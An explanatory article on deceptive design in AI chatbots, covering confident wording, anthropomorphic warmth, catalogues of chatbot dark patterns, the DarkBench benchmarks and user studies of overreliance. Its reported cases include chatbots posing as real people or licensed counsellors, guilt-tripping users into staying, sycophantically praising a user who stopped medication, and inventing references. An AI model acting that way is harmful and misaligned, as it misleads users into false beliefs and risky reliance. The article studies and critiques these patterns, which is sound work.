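# Deceptive design in conversational AI: how confident wording, tone of voice and human-like manner mislead users about reliability

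## What is a deceptive design pattern, and what changes when the interface talks?

A deceptive pattern is a design choice that misleads or manipulates users against their own interests. The idea comes from web design, where standard examples include a pre-ticked box and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI assistants, which people use by conversing in text or speech. An assistant has few boxes to tick, but it communicates through its wording, its manner and often a voice, and each of these can make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

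### From shopping baskets to a research field

The older name, "dark pattern", dates from July 2010, when Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, was collecting examples for a short conference talk. Designers already used the word "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, distinguished this from bad design crafted with care, and with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing what they otherwise would not have done. For example, budget airlines added insurance to customers' baskets unasked, and mailing lists demanded a long-forgotten password from anyone who wanted to unsubscribe. Brignull was interested in respectable companies that did this rather than outright scams. A public library of examples opened that August, and Brignull's later List Apart article, *Dark Patterns*, describes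 the library's purpose as naming and shaming. Brignull (2023), in *Deceptive Patterns*, dropped the word "dark" because of its negative associations.

A hidden opt-out on santander.com shows how a deceptive pattern works. Customers registering for an account could accept the terms and conditions above a long block of small print, which contained a little checkbox to stop the bank from selling their information. Nothing on the page was false, and anyone who read every line would have found the checkbox. But the design depended on people scanning web pages more than they read them.

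In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues put this case together with 117 others from social media, designers' blogs, news sites and their own daily use of products. They first tried to sort the collection by Brignull's types, but found that the list mixed contexts, strategies and outcomes. They then sorted it by the designer's apparent aim and arrived at five strategies. Nagging interrupts users repeatedly, and obstruction makes a task harder than necessary. Sneaking hides or delays important information. Forced action requires users to do one thing in order to get another. Interface interference, which includes Santander's checkbox, presents options on the screen in a way that favours some actions over others.

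This still left open what makes any of these patterns wrong. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions from academic papers, official reports and legislation and found no consistent idea behind them. The most common requirement, that the designer intend the effect, appeared in only eight. Some definitions did not fit the patterns listed under them. For example, Gray and colleagues referred to "deceptive functionality" in their definition but included nagging pop-ups, which do not deceive users.

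Mathur and colleagues identified six attributes of deceptive patterns rather than proposing a twentieth definition. Four concern the choices on offer: a pattern can burden some options more than others, remove options, treat one group of users worse than another, or conceal how it influences people. The other two concern information: a pattern can hide or delay what users need to know, or induce false beliefs through false statements, misleading statements or omissions. The paper also separates four grounds for objecting to a design: harm to the individual user, harm to people collectively, conflict with the aims of a regulation, and damage to autonomy, meaning people's right to act on their own reasons. The collective harm is easy to overlook. For example, shoppers who have learned to disbelieve "only two left" will also disbelieve it when a shop is telling the truth.

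In conversation, the information side matters most. An assistant that answers too confidently changes what the user believes about the answer. The user still has the same options, but chooses among them based on a mistaken belief.

### Words in place of buttons

Brignull points out in the 2023 book that the user interface of a voice device such as an Amazon Echo is the words and audio that come out of the speaker, along with the commands the device recognises. Taken literally, that makes phrasing part of interface design, just as the size and colour of a button are on a screen. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) build on a similar idea in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, their study of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's assistants. They argue that deceptive patterns in these systems work through tone and framing, whereas older ones worked through layout, and that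 the patterns arise during a conversation, without a single designer who writes them.

Santander's page could show the same checkbox to every customer, so one screenshot was enough to prove it. An assistant asked the same question twice may change its wording or its facts, so a screenshot of one overconfident answer proves little about the product. Evidence has to show how often such answers occur across many replies, which makes naming and shaming much less effective. The reply also depends on what the user has just typed. If a customer hesitates, the assistant produces another paragraph, which may well be reassuring. Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review of 28 studies, found that most of the automated tools for spotting deceptive patterns cannot yet handle this kind of back-and-forth.

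The larger change is in authorship. Brignull writes that if a website contains a deceptive pattern, its product manager should know why it exists and how it makes money. A specialist interviewed for *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024), a study of dark patterns and cognitive biases, went further and said the designer has complete control over the form a pattern takes. Neither remark fits an assistant's reply very well. The model's phrases come from its training data, and later tuning makes some of them more likely. The company's standing instructions may set a persona, and a product team decides whether the screen shows a disclaimer or a source beside the answer. People at each of these stages shape the reply, but none of them wrote a particular word, such as "definitely", into it.

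The old catalogue of deceptive patterns still has some use when the interface talks. *Rules Of Engagement* (2022), an early paper on unethical design in conversational interfaces, predicted that some established types would carry over and new ones would appear. Researchers have since drawn up lists for chatbots.

### One wrong answer, four ways

To illustrate the terms, suppose an American about to fly from Chicago to Toronto asks an assistant whether they can use a U.S. passport card instead of a passport book. The card is valid for certain land and sea crossings but not for international flights. The assistant gets this wrong in one of four ways.

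| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | You can fly to Canada with a U.S. passport card. |
| With a strengthener | You can definitely fly to Canada with a U.S. passport card. |
| With a hedge | I think you can fly to Canada with a U.S. passport card. |
| Warm, first-person | I'm so glad you asked, I know how stressful the night before a trip can be! You can fly to Canada with a U.S. passport card, and I'm right here if you need anything else. |

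Each version makes the same false claim. Epistemic markers are words or phrases that show how sure a speaker is. They include strengtheners, such as "definitely", which express certainty, and hedges, such as "I think", which express doubt. The plain statement has no marker but still suggests confidence, because people tend to leave markers out when they think they know something.

The warm version has no epistemic marker on its claim either. It has anthropomorphic cues, which are features of wording, voice or appearance that invite people to treat a system as a person. The cues here are a professed feeling, sympathy and an offer of company, none of which is relevant to passport cards. They may still affect how the answer comes across. Zinke-Wehlmann reports that such cues lead users to expect more understanding than the system has. The hedge "I think" expresses doubt, but it also presents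 a speaker who has thoughts, so an experiment that uses it can't separate the two effects unless it also tries an impersonal hedge such as "possibly".

Speech adds prosody, the pitch, speed, loudness, rhythm and pauses of an utterance as distinct from its words. A synthetic voice can say the plain statement briskly, with the pitch falling at the end, or slowly, with the pitch rising at the end and a filled pause (an "um" or "uh") before "Canada". A transcript that leaves out the filled pause would be the same for both. Voice and wording can also conflict, as when a confident-sounding voice reads out the hedge.

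Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer without checking it. A traveller who leaves the passport book at home because of the reply has relied on it, and because the reply is wrong, this is overreliance. A traveller who checks the airline's website first has done neither, even if they liked the answer. An experiment on the subject can use the same basic logic as this example, in which all four versions make the same claim, so any difference in overreliance between them comes from the manner of speaking.

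Whether "definitely" was out of place is a separate matter, and no single answer can settle it. It depends on calibration, the match between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level. If *c* is the confidence that an assistant expresses, perfect calibration means

P(correct | expressed confidence = *c*) = *c*

so that of a hundred answers given with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety are right. Words carry no such number, and a researcher has to decide, or find out from listeners, what level "definitely" conveys. A simpler measure avoids the problem. The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. If an assistant uses "definitely" in 200 answers and 60 of them are false, the rate is 30 per cent, and the word is close to worthless as a guide. If 2 are false, the rate is 1 per cent, and the passport answer is a rare miss by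 a signal that mostly helps people. The traveller sees the same sentence either way.

### Does a deceptive pattern need a deceiver?

The assistant with the 30 per cent rate may say "definitely" even though nobody intended or instructed it to sound certain. Researchers disagree about whether that would be a deceptive pattern.

Under Brignull's original distinction, a design that misleads by mistake is an antipattern, not a deceptive pattern. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, still make this distinction, attributing antipatterns to inexperience or ignorance and deceptive patterns to a purpose. They invoke Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity explains well enough. The specialists in *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* also strongly emphasised ill intent, although one said that regulation such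 as the EU's data protection law does not require it.

Requiring intent has two advantages. It reserves the accusation of deception for people who meant to deceive, and it separates trickery from ordinary error, which seems useful when the system in question makes so many ordinary errors. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) makes a related point about AI, that a requirement of intent lets one set aside systems that manipulate people only incidentally. In the sense the paper discusses, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so it doesn't need a mind. An assistant that says "definitely" merely out of habit would not meet this test, but it would if its planning included using certainty to stop awkward follow-up questions.

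Intent was an unreliable criterion even for websites, and much of the evidence for this comes from Brignull. His A List Apart article says that some businesses adopt dark patterns by accident and then won't give up the revenue. His 2023 book calls these cases "profitable accidents". The article also says that A/B testing, in which a company shows visitors different designs and keeps the one that performs best, may push the web toward trickery without anyone planning it. For example, a form with a confusing double negative wins because it collects more marketing consents than a clear one. Tuning a model on people's ratings can presumably produce a misleading tone in the same way. An intent test would miss both the form and the tone. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because proof of intent lies in emails and meetings, and may not exist when authorship is as scattered as it is in conversational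 AI. A company could even avoid the label by deliberately not measuring anything.

Shi and colleagues define LLM dark patterns by their effect, as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users toward beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. They ascribe no intent to the model and take no position on the developer's. In their introduction they speak of preserving a focus on "manipulative intent", but their formal definition does not require it. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect". By this standard the 30 per cent assistant counts as a dark pattern if travellers rely on "definitely" more than on the plain statement, which an outsider can test without seeing internal documents.

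The effect test is imprecise because almost any answer, even a correct one in plain words, steers somebody toward a belief they might not otherwise have held. The test relies on the phrase "manipulative or deceptive" to exclude such answers, but that phrase is what needs defining. Mathur and colleagues raise a similar worry about autonomy as a standard, since it also covers designs whose influence does people good and gives no clear line between persuading someone and violating their autonomy. Effects also differ from person to person, and a frequent flyer would not be misled by any of the four versions of the passport answer.

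Calibration makes it easier to judge whether confident wording is deceptive. Wording that increases users' reliance on an answer helps them if it tracks the answer's accuracy and misleads them if it doesn't, whether or not anyone intended it to. Researchers can measure both the effect on reliance and the match with accuracy. Warmth has no comparable standard, because there is no rate of correct answers that a sympathetic remark should match. The question of when a friendly manner becomes deceptive is therefore likely to remain more contested.

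Other work falls between the two camps. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system can score high on one and low on another. The passport answer is harmful but unintended, and it is partly covert, because users can see the word "definitely" but not how often answers containing it are wrong. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility of replacing intent with foreseeability of harm, as in the law of negligence, which suits this case better than either camp's position. Gray and colleagues asked in 2018 whether designers become culpable once they learn of a pattern's harmful effects. In the passport case, the effect on travellers would determine whether a deceptive pattern exists, and blame would depend on what the company knew or should have found out. The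 30 per cent error rate is an oversight until someone counts the 60 wrong answers in 200, but keeping the same wording in the next version after that is a design choice.

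## Which deceptive patterns have been found in chatbots, and do users notice them?

Two catalogues from 2026 describe deceptive patterns that chatbots can produce. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, lists 37, and Shi and colleagues list 11. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) estimate how often language models produce some of these patterns. Both catalogues include false information delivered with confidence, but neither benchmark measures it properly. When Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people about deceptive patterns, their example of false authority was blatant.

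### CDT's 37 patterns

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, built the CDT list from patterns that other researchers had identified in websites, games, social media and robots. They kept those that could apply to a chatbot, then looked for examples in current products. Some examples come from news reports and lawsuits. Others are replies to the researchers' own prompts, and the researchers warn that another user might not get the same replies.

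The list can therefore include patterns that no one has seen in a chatbot. Joshi and colleagues include showing advertisements to users at emotionally vulnerable moments and making users pay to keep a persona or chat history they already have, though they have no evidence that companies do either. The full table has 33 rows and reaches the total of 37 only if double entries, such as "Sneaky Purchase / Disguised Ads", count as two.

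Three of the five groups have little to do with reliability. "Data and memory exploitation" covers ways of obtaining and keeping personal information. When the researchers offered to tell Meta's assistant a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although company employees may read chat logs. "User autonomy compromised for engagement" covers ways of keeping people in the conversation, such as ending a reply with a teaser about what the chatbot could reveal next. "Incentivized and coercive monetization" covers ways of getting users to spend money. The companion app Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid subscription to open.

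The group called "informationally misleading design" is closest to the subject of confident wording. It has eight patterns, and four of them give users a false idea of what the chatbot is or can do:

- Unrealistic product presentation is misleading marketing. Replika's opening screen promises "a companion that truly cares".
- Obviously faking capabilities means producing signs of empathy or understanding that the system doesn't have. The name is unfortunate, since the pattern presumably does most harm when the fakery isn't obvious.
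- Misrepresenting means making false statements about the product, as when chatbots told users that they never hallucinate.
- Impersonation means borrowing the identity of a real person. On Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, a user could type a celebrity's name and get a bot with a matching profile, photo and voice.

The worst case in the group involved misrepresentation. A Meta chatbot repeatedly told a 76-year-old man that he was talking to a real woman and gave him the address of "her" apartment. Reuters reported that he left home to meet her and died before returning.

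Two more patterns concern the content of answers. The first is hallucination, which Joshi and colleagues define as fictional, erroneous or unsubstantiated information that a chatbot states confidently. By that definition, the passport-card answer with "definitely" is a hallucination, while the version with "I think" arguably isn't. The definition reflects a sensible intuition about what misleads people, but it combines the error with the way the chatbot expresses it, so it can't be used to show how much harm the confident delivery adds. The second pattern is selective framing, which means stressing some information and leaving out the rest. It can make a chatbot sound too sure, even without a strengthener, by suggesting that a question has a single, simple answer when it doesn't.

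The last two patterns in the group, reduced friction and bad defaults, involve ordinary screen design. For instance, ChatGPT's reminder to take a break showed "Keep chatting" in a large black button and the option to leave, "This was helpful", in small plain text.

The seven patterns of "false social and emotional connection" encourage users to form a bond with the software. Playacting, the most general, means pretending to have memories, emotions or personal experiences, as when a companion chatbot discusses what it liked about a film it "watched". Cuteness covers attractive avatars. Sycophancy is a tendency to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Playing on emotions and confirm-shaming use guilt or shame to influence what the user does next. Joshi and colleagues cite research by Julian De Freitas and others, which found that when people tried to end conversations with companion chatbots, the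 chatbot tried to keep them there with guilt or the fear of missing out in 37 per cent of cases. Such tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The remaining two patterns are tailoring emotional appeals to an individual user and exploiting moments of vulnerability.

This group is hard to separate from the previous one. A chatbot that talks about its own feelings is the table's example of obviously faking capabilities, but it also meets the definition of playacting. "I'm so glad you asked", from the warm version of the passport answer, would fit both. Sycophancy is even harder to place. Joshi and colleagues mention it under misleading design in their summary, refer readers to the engagement group for it in a later passage, and finally put it under false connection. I don't think carelessness fully explains this. Agreeing with a user's false belief both misinforms the user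 and strengthens their bond with the chatbot, so sycophancy is hard to classify by type of harm.

Joshi and colleagues don't consider every pattern harmful on its own, and they accept that some users want a chatbot that playacts. They list playing on emotions, targeting vulnerable users and sneaky purchases as examples of practices to avoid entirely. Most of the other patterns become worrying in combination, for instance when a user welcomes an attachment to the chatbot that later helps to sell them a subscription.

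### Eleven patterns, checked against incident reports

Shi and colleagues also drafted their list of patterns from the literature, but then revised it by coding 482 reported incidents labelled "LLM" or "chatbot" in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. When an incident didn't fit, they revised a definition, merged two categories or considered a new one. They added a category only if several incidents from different sources had the same structure. Five of the eleven patterns came from earlier research and six from the incidents.

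Three of the patterns prolong use: interaction padding (needlessly long replies and follow-up questions), excessive flattery, and simulated emotional and sexual intimacy. Sycophantic agreement and ideological steering affect what users believe. Unprompted intimacy probing and behavioural profiling draw out personal information. Brand favouritism and simulated authority influence decisions. Opaque training data sources and opaque reasoning processes hide where an answer came from. Shi and colleagues wanted a varied set of realistic cases for their interviews, not a complete taxonomy.

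Simulated authority means speaking in the tone of a doctor, lawyer or other adviser without the expertise or the accountability. Shi and colleagues drew this pattern from incidents that included chatbots presenting themselves as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials and then giving concrete guidance. They compare it to impersonation in computer games, where a system takes on a false identity to influence the player. A chatbot can do this with language alone, through a declared role, expert-sounding phrasing or a confident tone. They warn that people may mistake confidence for credibility when a lot is at stake.

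This definition covers both false claims of credentials and an authoritative tone. Users can check a false statement such as "I am a licensed counsellor", but an authoritative tone contains no claim, so a user who objects to it has nothing specific to point to. A chatbot can follow a rule against false credentials and still use an authoritative tone in every reply.

A chatbot uses opaque reasoning when it gives answers whose basis the user can't see and supports them with invented facts or misleading justifications. The answers seem confident and coherent, which makes them hard to challenge even when the logic behind them is faulty or made up. In the interview scenario, an assistant answers a query with a list of academic references that look fabricated. The author, year and journal title give the impression that somebody has looked the work up, and the user can only discover otherwise by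 searching for each item. Shi and colleagues liken this to misdirection in older interfaces, because a fluent explanation draws attention away from the missing reasoning. Unlike those interfaces, a language model can produce a detailed justification for almost anything.

Opaque reasoning is deceptive because the support given for an answer is invented, which gives people a reason to stop checking. Defining the pattern by hidden processing alone would be far too broad, since users can't see the computation behind any answer from a language model, including the correct ones.

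The incidents are evidence that these patterns occur in real products, which the CDT method doesn't require. But they can't show how common the patterns are, because the databases contain only what journalists and members of the public thought worth reporting. A bot with a fake therapist's licence is more likely to get into the news than an assistant that says "definitely" about a passport card, unless the answer has serious consequences for the traveller. This may be why neither catalogue has a separate entry for overconfident wording and both include it under something more conspicuous.

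### How often models produce the patterns

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how often chatbots use deceptive patterns. The researchers wrote adversarial prompts, which are intended to bring out a particular behaviour, then had language models generate more in the same style and reviewed them. The resulting 660 prompts cover six categories: brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention (fostering a sense of friendship), anthropomorphization (suggesting that the chatbot is a person), sycophancy (reinforcing a user's false beliefs), harmful generation (producing dangerous content) and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it).

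Fourteen models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, answered each prompt once, producing 9,240 short conversations. Three AI models then checked each conversation for the pattern being tested. On average, 48 per cent contained it. Averages ranged from 30 to 61 per cent across models, and from 13 per cent for sycophancy to 79 per cent for sneaking across categories. The spread between models was widest for anthropomorphization, which appeared in 1 per cent of the relevant replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76 per cent of those from Mixtral 8x7B. All the models were asked the same questions, such as whether they considered themselves empathetic, so a high rate was avoidable even with the technology of the time.

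Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Kran and colleagues had three people label 1,680 examples and compared their labels with those of the AI judges, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.90 for every judge on harmful generation, but between 0.64 and 0.75 on anthropomorphization and only between 0.42 and 0.56 on sneaking, the most common pattern. Labelling sneaking involves deciding whether a corrected sentence still means the same thing, which appears to be subjective.

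Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their data can't establish that, because a high rate of brand bias in the output doesn't show that anyone intended it. This matters to those who think a deceptive pattern requires intent.

In March 2026, Liu, Jing and colleagues published *DarkBench+*, an enlarged version that expanded the six categories to ten. They tested nearly 40 models on 2,088 Chinese and English items, which they wrote in Chinese and translated. Three AI judges again scored the responses, this time by majority vote, and human experts checked a sample. Two of the new categories apply to every model. Asymmetry abuse is taking advantage of a user's admitted ignorance, and substantive evasion is dodging a difficult question while appearing to answer it. The other two, credibility hijacking and sophistry, apply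 only to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The overall rate was 28.2 per cent in Chinese and 28.9 per cent in English. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning switched on, had the lowest rates, at about 18 per cent in Chinese and 12 per cent in English. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at about 37 and 44 per cent. User retention was by far the most frequent pattern, at 72 per cent in Chinese and 75 per cent in English. Anthropomorphization was down to 4 per cent in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, and no model exceeded 16 per cent.

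Most of the apparent improvement since the first benchmark may come from differences between the tests. Both teams tested Llama 3 70B, a model whose weights are public and don't change. Kran and colleagues found anthropomorphization in 60 per cent of its relevant replies, while Liu and colleagues found it in 5 per cent in Chinese and none in English. The model's overall rate was 61 per cent in the first benchmark and 30 per cent in the English part of the second. Because the rate for an unchanged model roughly halved, the fall in the average from 48 to 29 per cent is poor evidence that newer models behave better.

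Differences in prompts, categories and judges could all contribute to the gap. The treatment of refusals also matters, because Liu and colleagues left out any prompt that a model refused for safety reasons. A model that refused 90 out of 100 dangerous requests and gave harmful answers to the other 10 would therefore score 100 per cent on harmful generation.

Comparisons within one benchmark are safer, but a paper's summary can still overstate its results. Liu and colleagues write that the Claude models behave consistently in both languages, but in their results Claude Opus 4's rate is about 50% higher in Chinese than in English. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so the figures don't describe the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

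### Overconfident wording is missing from the benchmarks

DarkBench has no category for confident wording. If its judges read the four versions of the passport answer, they might mark the false claim as harmful, but they would have to do so in all four, so the word "definitely" would not change the score. The warm version might count as user retention because it offers company.

DarkBench+ tests for credibility hijacking, which Liu and colleagues define as manipulating the display of a model's reasoning so that users overestimate how reliable or authoritative the answer is. Across ten reasoning models, the average rate was 26.7 per cent, ranging from about 5 per cent for Hunyuan-T1 to nearly 60 per cent for GLM-Z1-32B. But the test covers only models that show their reasoning, and the judges score how replies are presented, not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Measuring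 how often models are overconfident would require questions with known answers.

The table shows where each source puts the features of manner that bear on reliability.

| Feature | Joshi and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Kran and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims made with confidence | Hallucinations | Opaque reasoning processes | No category | Credibility hijacking (reasoning models only) |
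| Claimed expertise | Misrepresenting | Simulated authority | Anthropomorphization, if the chatbot poses as a person | Credibility hijacking (reasoning models only) |
| Professed feelings or friendship | Obviously faking capabilities; playacting | Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | Anthropomorphization; user retention | Anthropomorphization; user retention |
| Agreement and praise | Sycophancy | Sycophantic agreement; excessive flattery | Sycophancy | Sycophancy |

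The benchmarks also say less about ordinary use than their percentages suggest. Suppose that conversations of type *k* make up a share *w* of all use, and that a pattern appears in a proportion *r* of them. The rate that users encounter is then

overall rate = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ

summed over all types of conversation. A benchmark estimates *r* for a few types, which its makers chose because they expected the pattern there, and contains no information about *w*. In the user-retention prompts, for example, people ask for friendship and emotional support. One sample prompt comes from somebody who has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and says they could really use a friend. A kind reply to that message may well count as fostering friendship, so a rate of 75 per cent is not very surprising. If 2 per cent of real conversations were like this (an invented figure), they would contribute 1.5 percentage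 points to the overall rate.

Kran and colleagues call it "expected behavior" that models show deceptive patterns under adversarial prompts. Researchers can still use such prompts to compare models under equal conditions and reveal behaviour that rarely comes up by chance. Some of the prompts aren't very adversarial. The sneaking prompts, for example, ask a model to correct the grammar of an opinion, which is a normal request.

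The benchmarks may also miss patterns in real products. Every test is a single exchange, whereas flattery or emotional pressure can build up over weeks. Kran and colleagues say they couldn't test the private instructions companies add to their chatbots. These instructions may give the model a persona or tell it to be friendly.

Adversarial prompts are probably the wrong way to test chatbots for overconfidence. The traveller with the passport card asked a simple factual question. Such questions make up a large share of use, so even a low rate of confident errors would reach many people. A fair test would draw its questions from what users really ask.

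### What 34 users noticed

Of these four teams, only Shi and colleagues asked users. They recruited 34 people aged 18 to 29 through a social media advertisement that didn't mention manipulation. All used language models regularly, and many were students of computing or design. In a video call of 60 to 90 minutes, each participant read eleven scenarios, one for each pattern. Each scenario had a user's request and two replies in random order, one containing the pattern and one neutral. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. If a participant saw nothing, the interviewer explained the pattern, and they then discussed which reply the participant preferred and who was to blame.

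The number who noticed varied a great deal:

| Pattern | Participants who noticed it, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | 31 |
| Simulated authority | 29 |
| Interaction padding | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Opaque training data sources | 15 |

These counts are a better guide than the paper's totals, which conflict. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases, or 83 per cent, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11, or 68 per cent. The larger figure may include people who agreed only after hearing the explanation, though Shi and colleagues don't say so.

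Participants noticed the patterns that broke an obvious rule. In the intimacy scenario, a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old. In the authority scenario, a chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental-health counsellor and gave a licence number, which participants questioned at once. One called it "so fake". Participants recognised the brand favouritism from unrequested links to Amazon products. Experience also helped one participant, who spotted the doubtful references in the opaque-reasoning scenario after often receiving links from ChatGPT that didn't match their supposed content.

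The patterns people missed looked like normal chatbot behaviour. Long replies seemed thorough, and compliments seemed polite. Some participants cared only about whether the reply contained the answer they needed, and paid little attention to its wording. Others trusted the system more than themselves. In the flattery scenario, a user asks for an honest estimate of their IQ and the assistant offers 130 to 140, in the top 1 to 2 per cent of the population. One participant, who rated their own knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said they would immediately assume this was right. Across the whole group, however, self-rated knowledge of AI was not consistently related to how many patterns people noticed.

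Users probably notice deceptive patterns less often in daily life than participants did in these interviews. Someone using an assistant sees one reply, with no neutral version beside it and nobody asking whether it feels manipulative. In the sycophancy scenario, the user has stopped taking medication and feels spiritually awakened, and the assistant says it is proud of them. One participant found this heart-warming and felt deceived only after reading the other reply, which recommended speaking to a healthcare provider. After two or three scenarios, the participants must also have had a good idea of what they were looking for.

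The study has other limits, some of which could push the numbers the other way. A few participants struggled with unfamiliar subjects such as U.S. election rules, and might have noticed more in a field they knew. Each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so the 17 for flattery reflects one flattering answer to one question about IQ. With so few participants, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The participants were also young, frequent users, not a random sample of any population. All the replies were text, so the study didn't test tone of voice.

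The simulated authority result is weak evidence that people notice confident wording. Shi and colleagues list an overconfident tone among the cues that alerted people, but in this scenario the tone came with a fake licence, so the 29 who noticed may have reacted to the licence alone. No scenario held the facts constant and changed only how sure the assistant sounded, as the passport example does. I expect most people would miss a plain "definitely", since about half the participants overlooked flattery and padding, which both look like ordinary good service.

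Who participants blamed also depended on the form the deception took. For the fake counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 blamed nobody. For the doubtful references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Participants apparently saw the false licence as somebody's decision and the invented references as a malfunction, even though a language model may have generated both in the same way. In the flattery scenario, 6 participants held the user responsible for believing the flattery.

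Most participants who recognised a deceptive pattern preferred the neutral reply, but Shi and colleagues counted 57 cases in which someone recognised the pattern but still chose the deceptive one. Eight of these were in the flattery scenario, where the neutral assistant answered honestly that it couldn't estimate anyone's IQ from a conversation. One participant didn't entirely believe the flattering reply but preferred it because it gave an exact number and the honest one was vague.

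## How does confident wording mislead people about accuracy?

People usually can't tell how likely an assistant's answer is to be right, so they judge it partly by how it sounds. They find an answer more reliable when it uses words that express certainty and less reliable when it hedges. A long explanation also adds credibility, and even a plain statement sounds confident. But in the language models researchers have measured, confident wording is only loosely related to accuracy, or not related at all.

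### What readers infer from the wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answers. In a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent, 25 people each saw 106 questions about obscure capital cities, but only the beginning of the agent's replies, such as "I'm certain it's...". For each question, they chose to rely on the agent's answer or to look it up later. They relied on the agent nearly 90 per cent of the time when its reply began with an expression of certainty, and looked the answer up about 90 per cent of the time when it began with a hedge. They relied on replies with plain openings, such as "The answer is...", as often as on those that expressed certainty.

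The result for plain statements matters most in practice, because assistants seldom use epistemic markers unless asked to. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 exam questions without mentioning confidence, about 5 per cent of the answers contained a marker. Deleting "definitely" from the passport-card example would probably have done little to protect the traveller.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a definition that fits this finding. In it, a plain "is" expresses certainty and "might" expresses uncertainty, so a model is overconfident whenever it asserts something that the evidence leaves open. The overconfidence rate is narrower because it excludes wrong answers that sound certain without a strengthener.

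Marvin's players had only the opening words to judge by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people complete answers with explanations. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, had 301 participants in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

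The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which ordinary users never see. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would favour the correct answer 50 per cent of the time. The models' internal probabilities favoured it 75 to 78 per cent of the time, but the participants' estimates did so only 59 to 60 per cent of the time. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt that readers couldn't recover from the explanations.

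Participants also thought the models were more accurate on the exam questions than they were. The choice of questions partly explains the size of that error. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, and the two models got only about half of them right. People whose expectations came from easier questions would have overestimated accuracy here even if the wording had been neutral.

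A second experiment varied the wording directly. The models rewrote their explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. Participants' confidence rose with each step in expressed certainty for all three models. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than responses of about nine words that gave no reason.

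The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same scale, where 50 per cent is guessing, participants scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare responses. Readers presumably take reasons as a sign that an answer is well supported, but a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer. Deleting the strengtheners from a long wrong answer would not remove the credibility it gains from giving reasons.

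Even when people respond to a phrase such as "probably" in the expected direction, they disagree about how much confidence it expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 80 answers in each of seven languages, with wording that ranged from very doubtful to very sure. They asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer suggested. In English, the average range was 39 to 61 per cent, and some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, account for such disagreement by representing the meaning of a phrase as a spread of probabilities, which records both the average interpretation and how far readers agree. An assistant that uses "probably" in a way that matches the average interpretation can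 still mislead readers who take it to mean "almost certainly".

### How often strongly worded answers are wrong

Trusting a strengthener is a mistake only if the answers that contain it are often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked the nine models from 2023 to express their confidence, 47 per cent of the answers with strengtheners were incorrect, compared with 68 per cent of the answers with hedges.

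The most detailed later figures come from Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, repeating each question three times per model. Every prompt began with ten example answers, five expressing certainty, as in "It's definitely D", and five expressing doubt, so that the models would also express certainty or doubt in their own answers.

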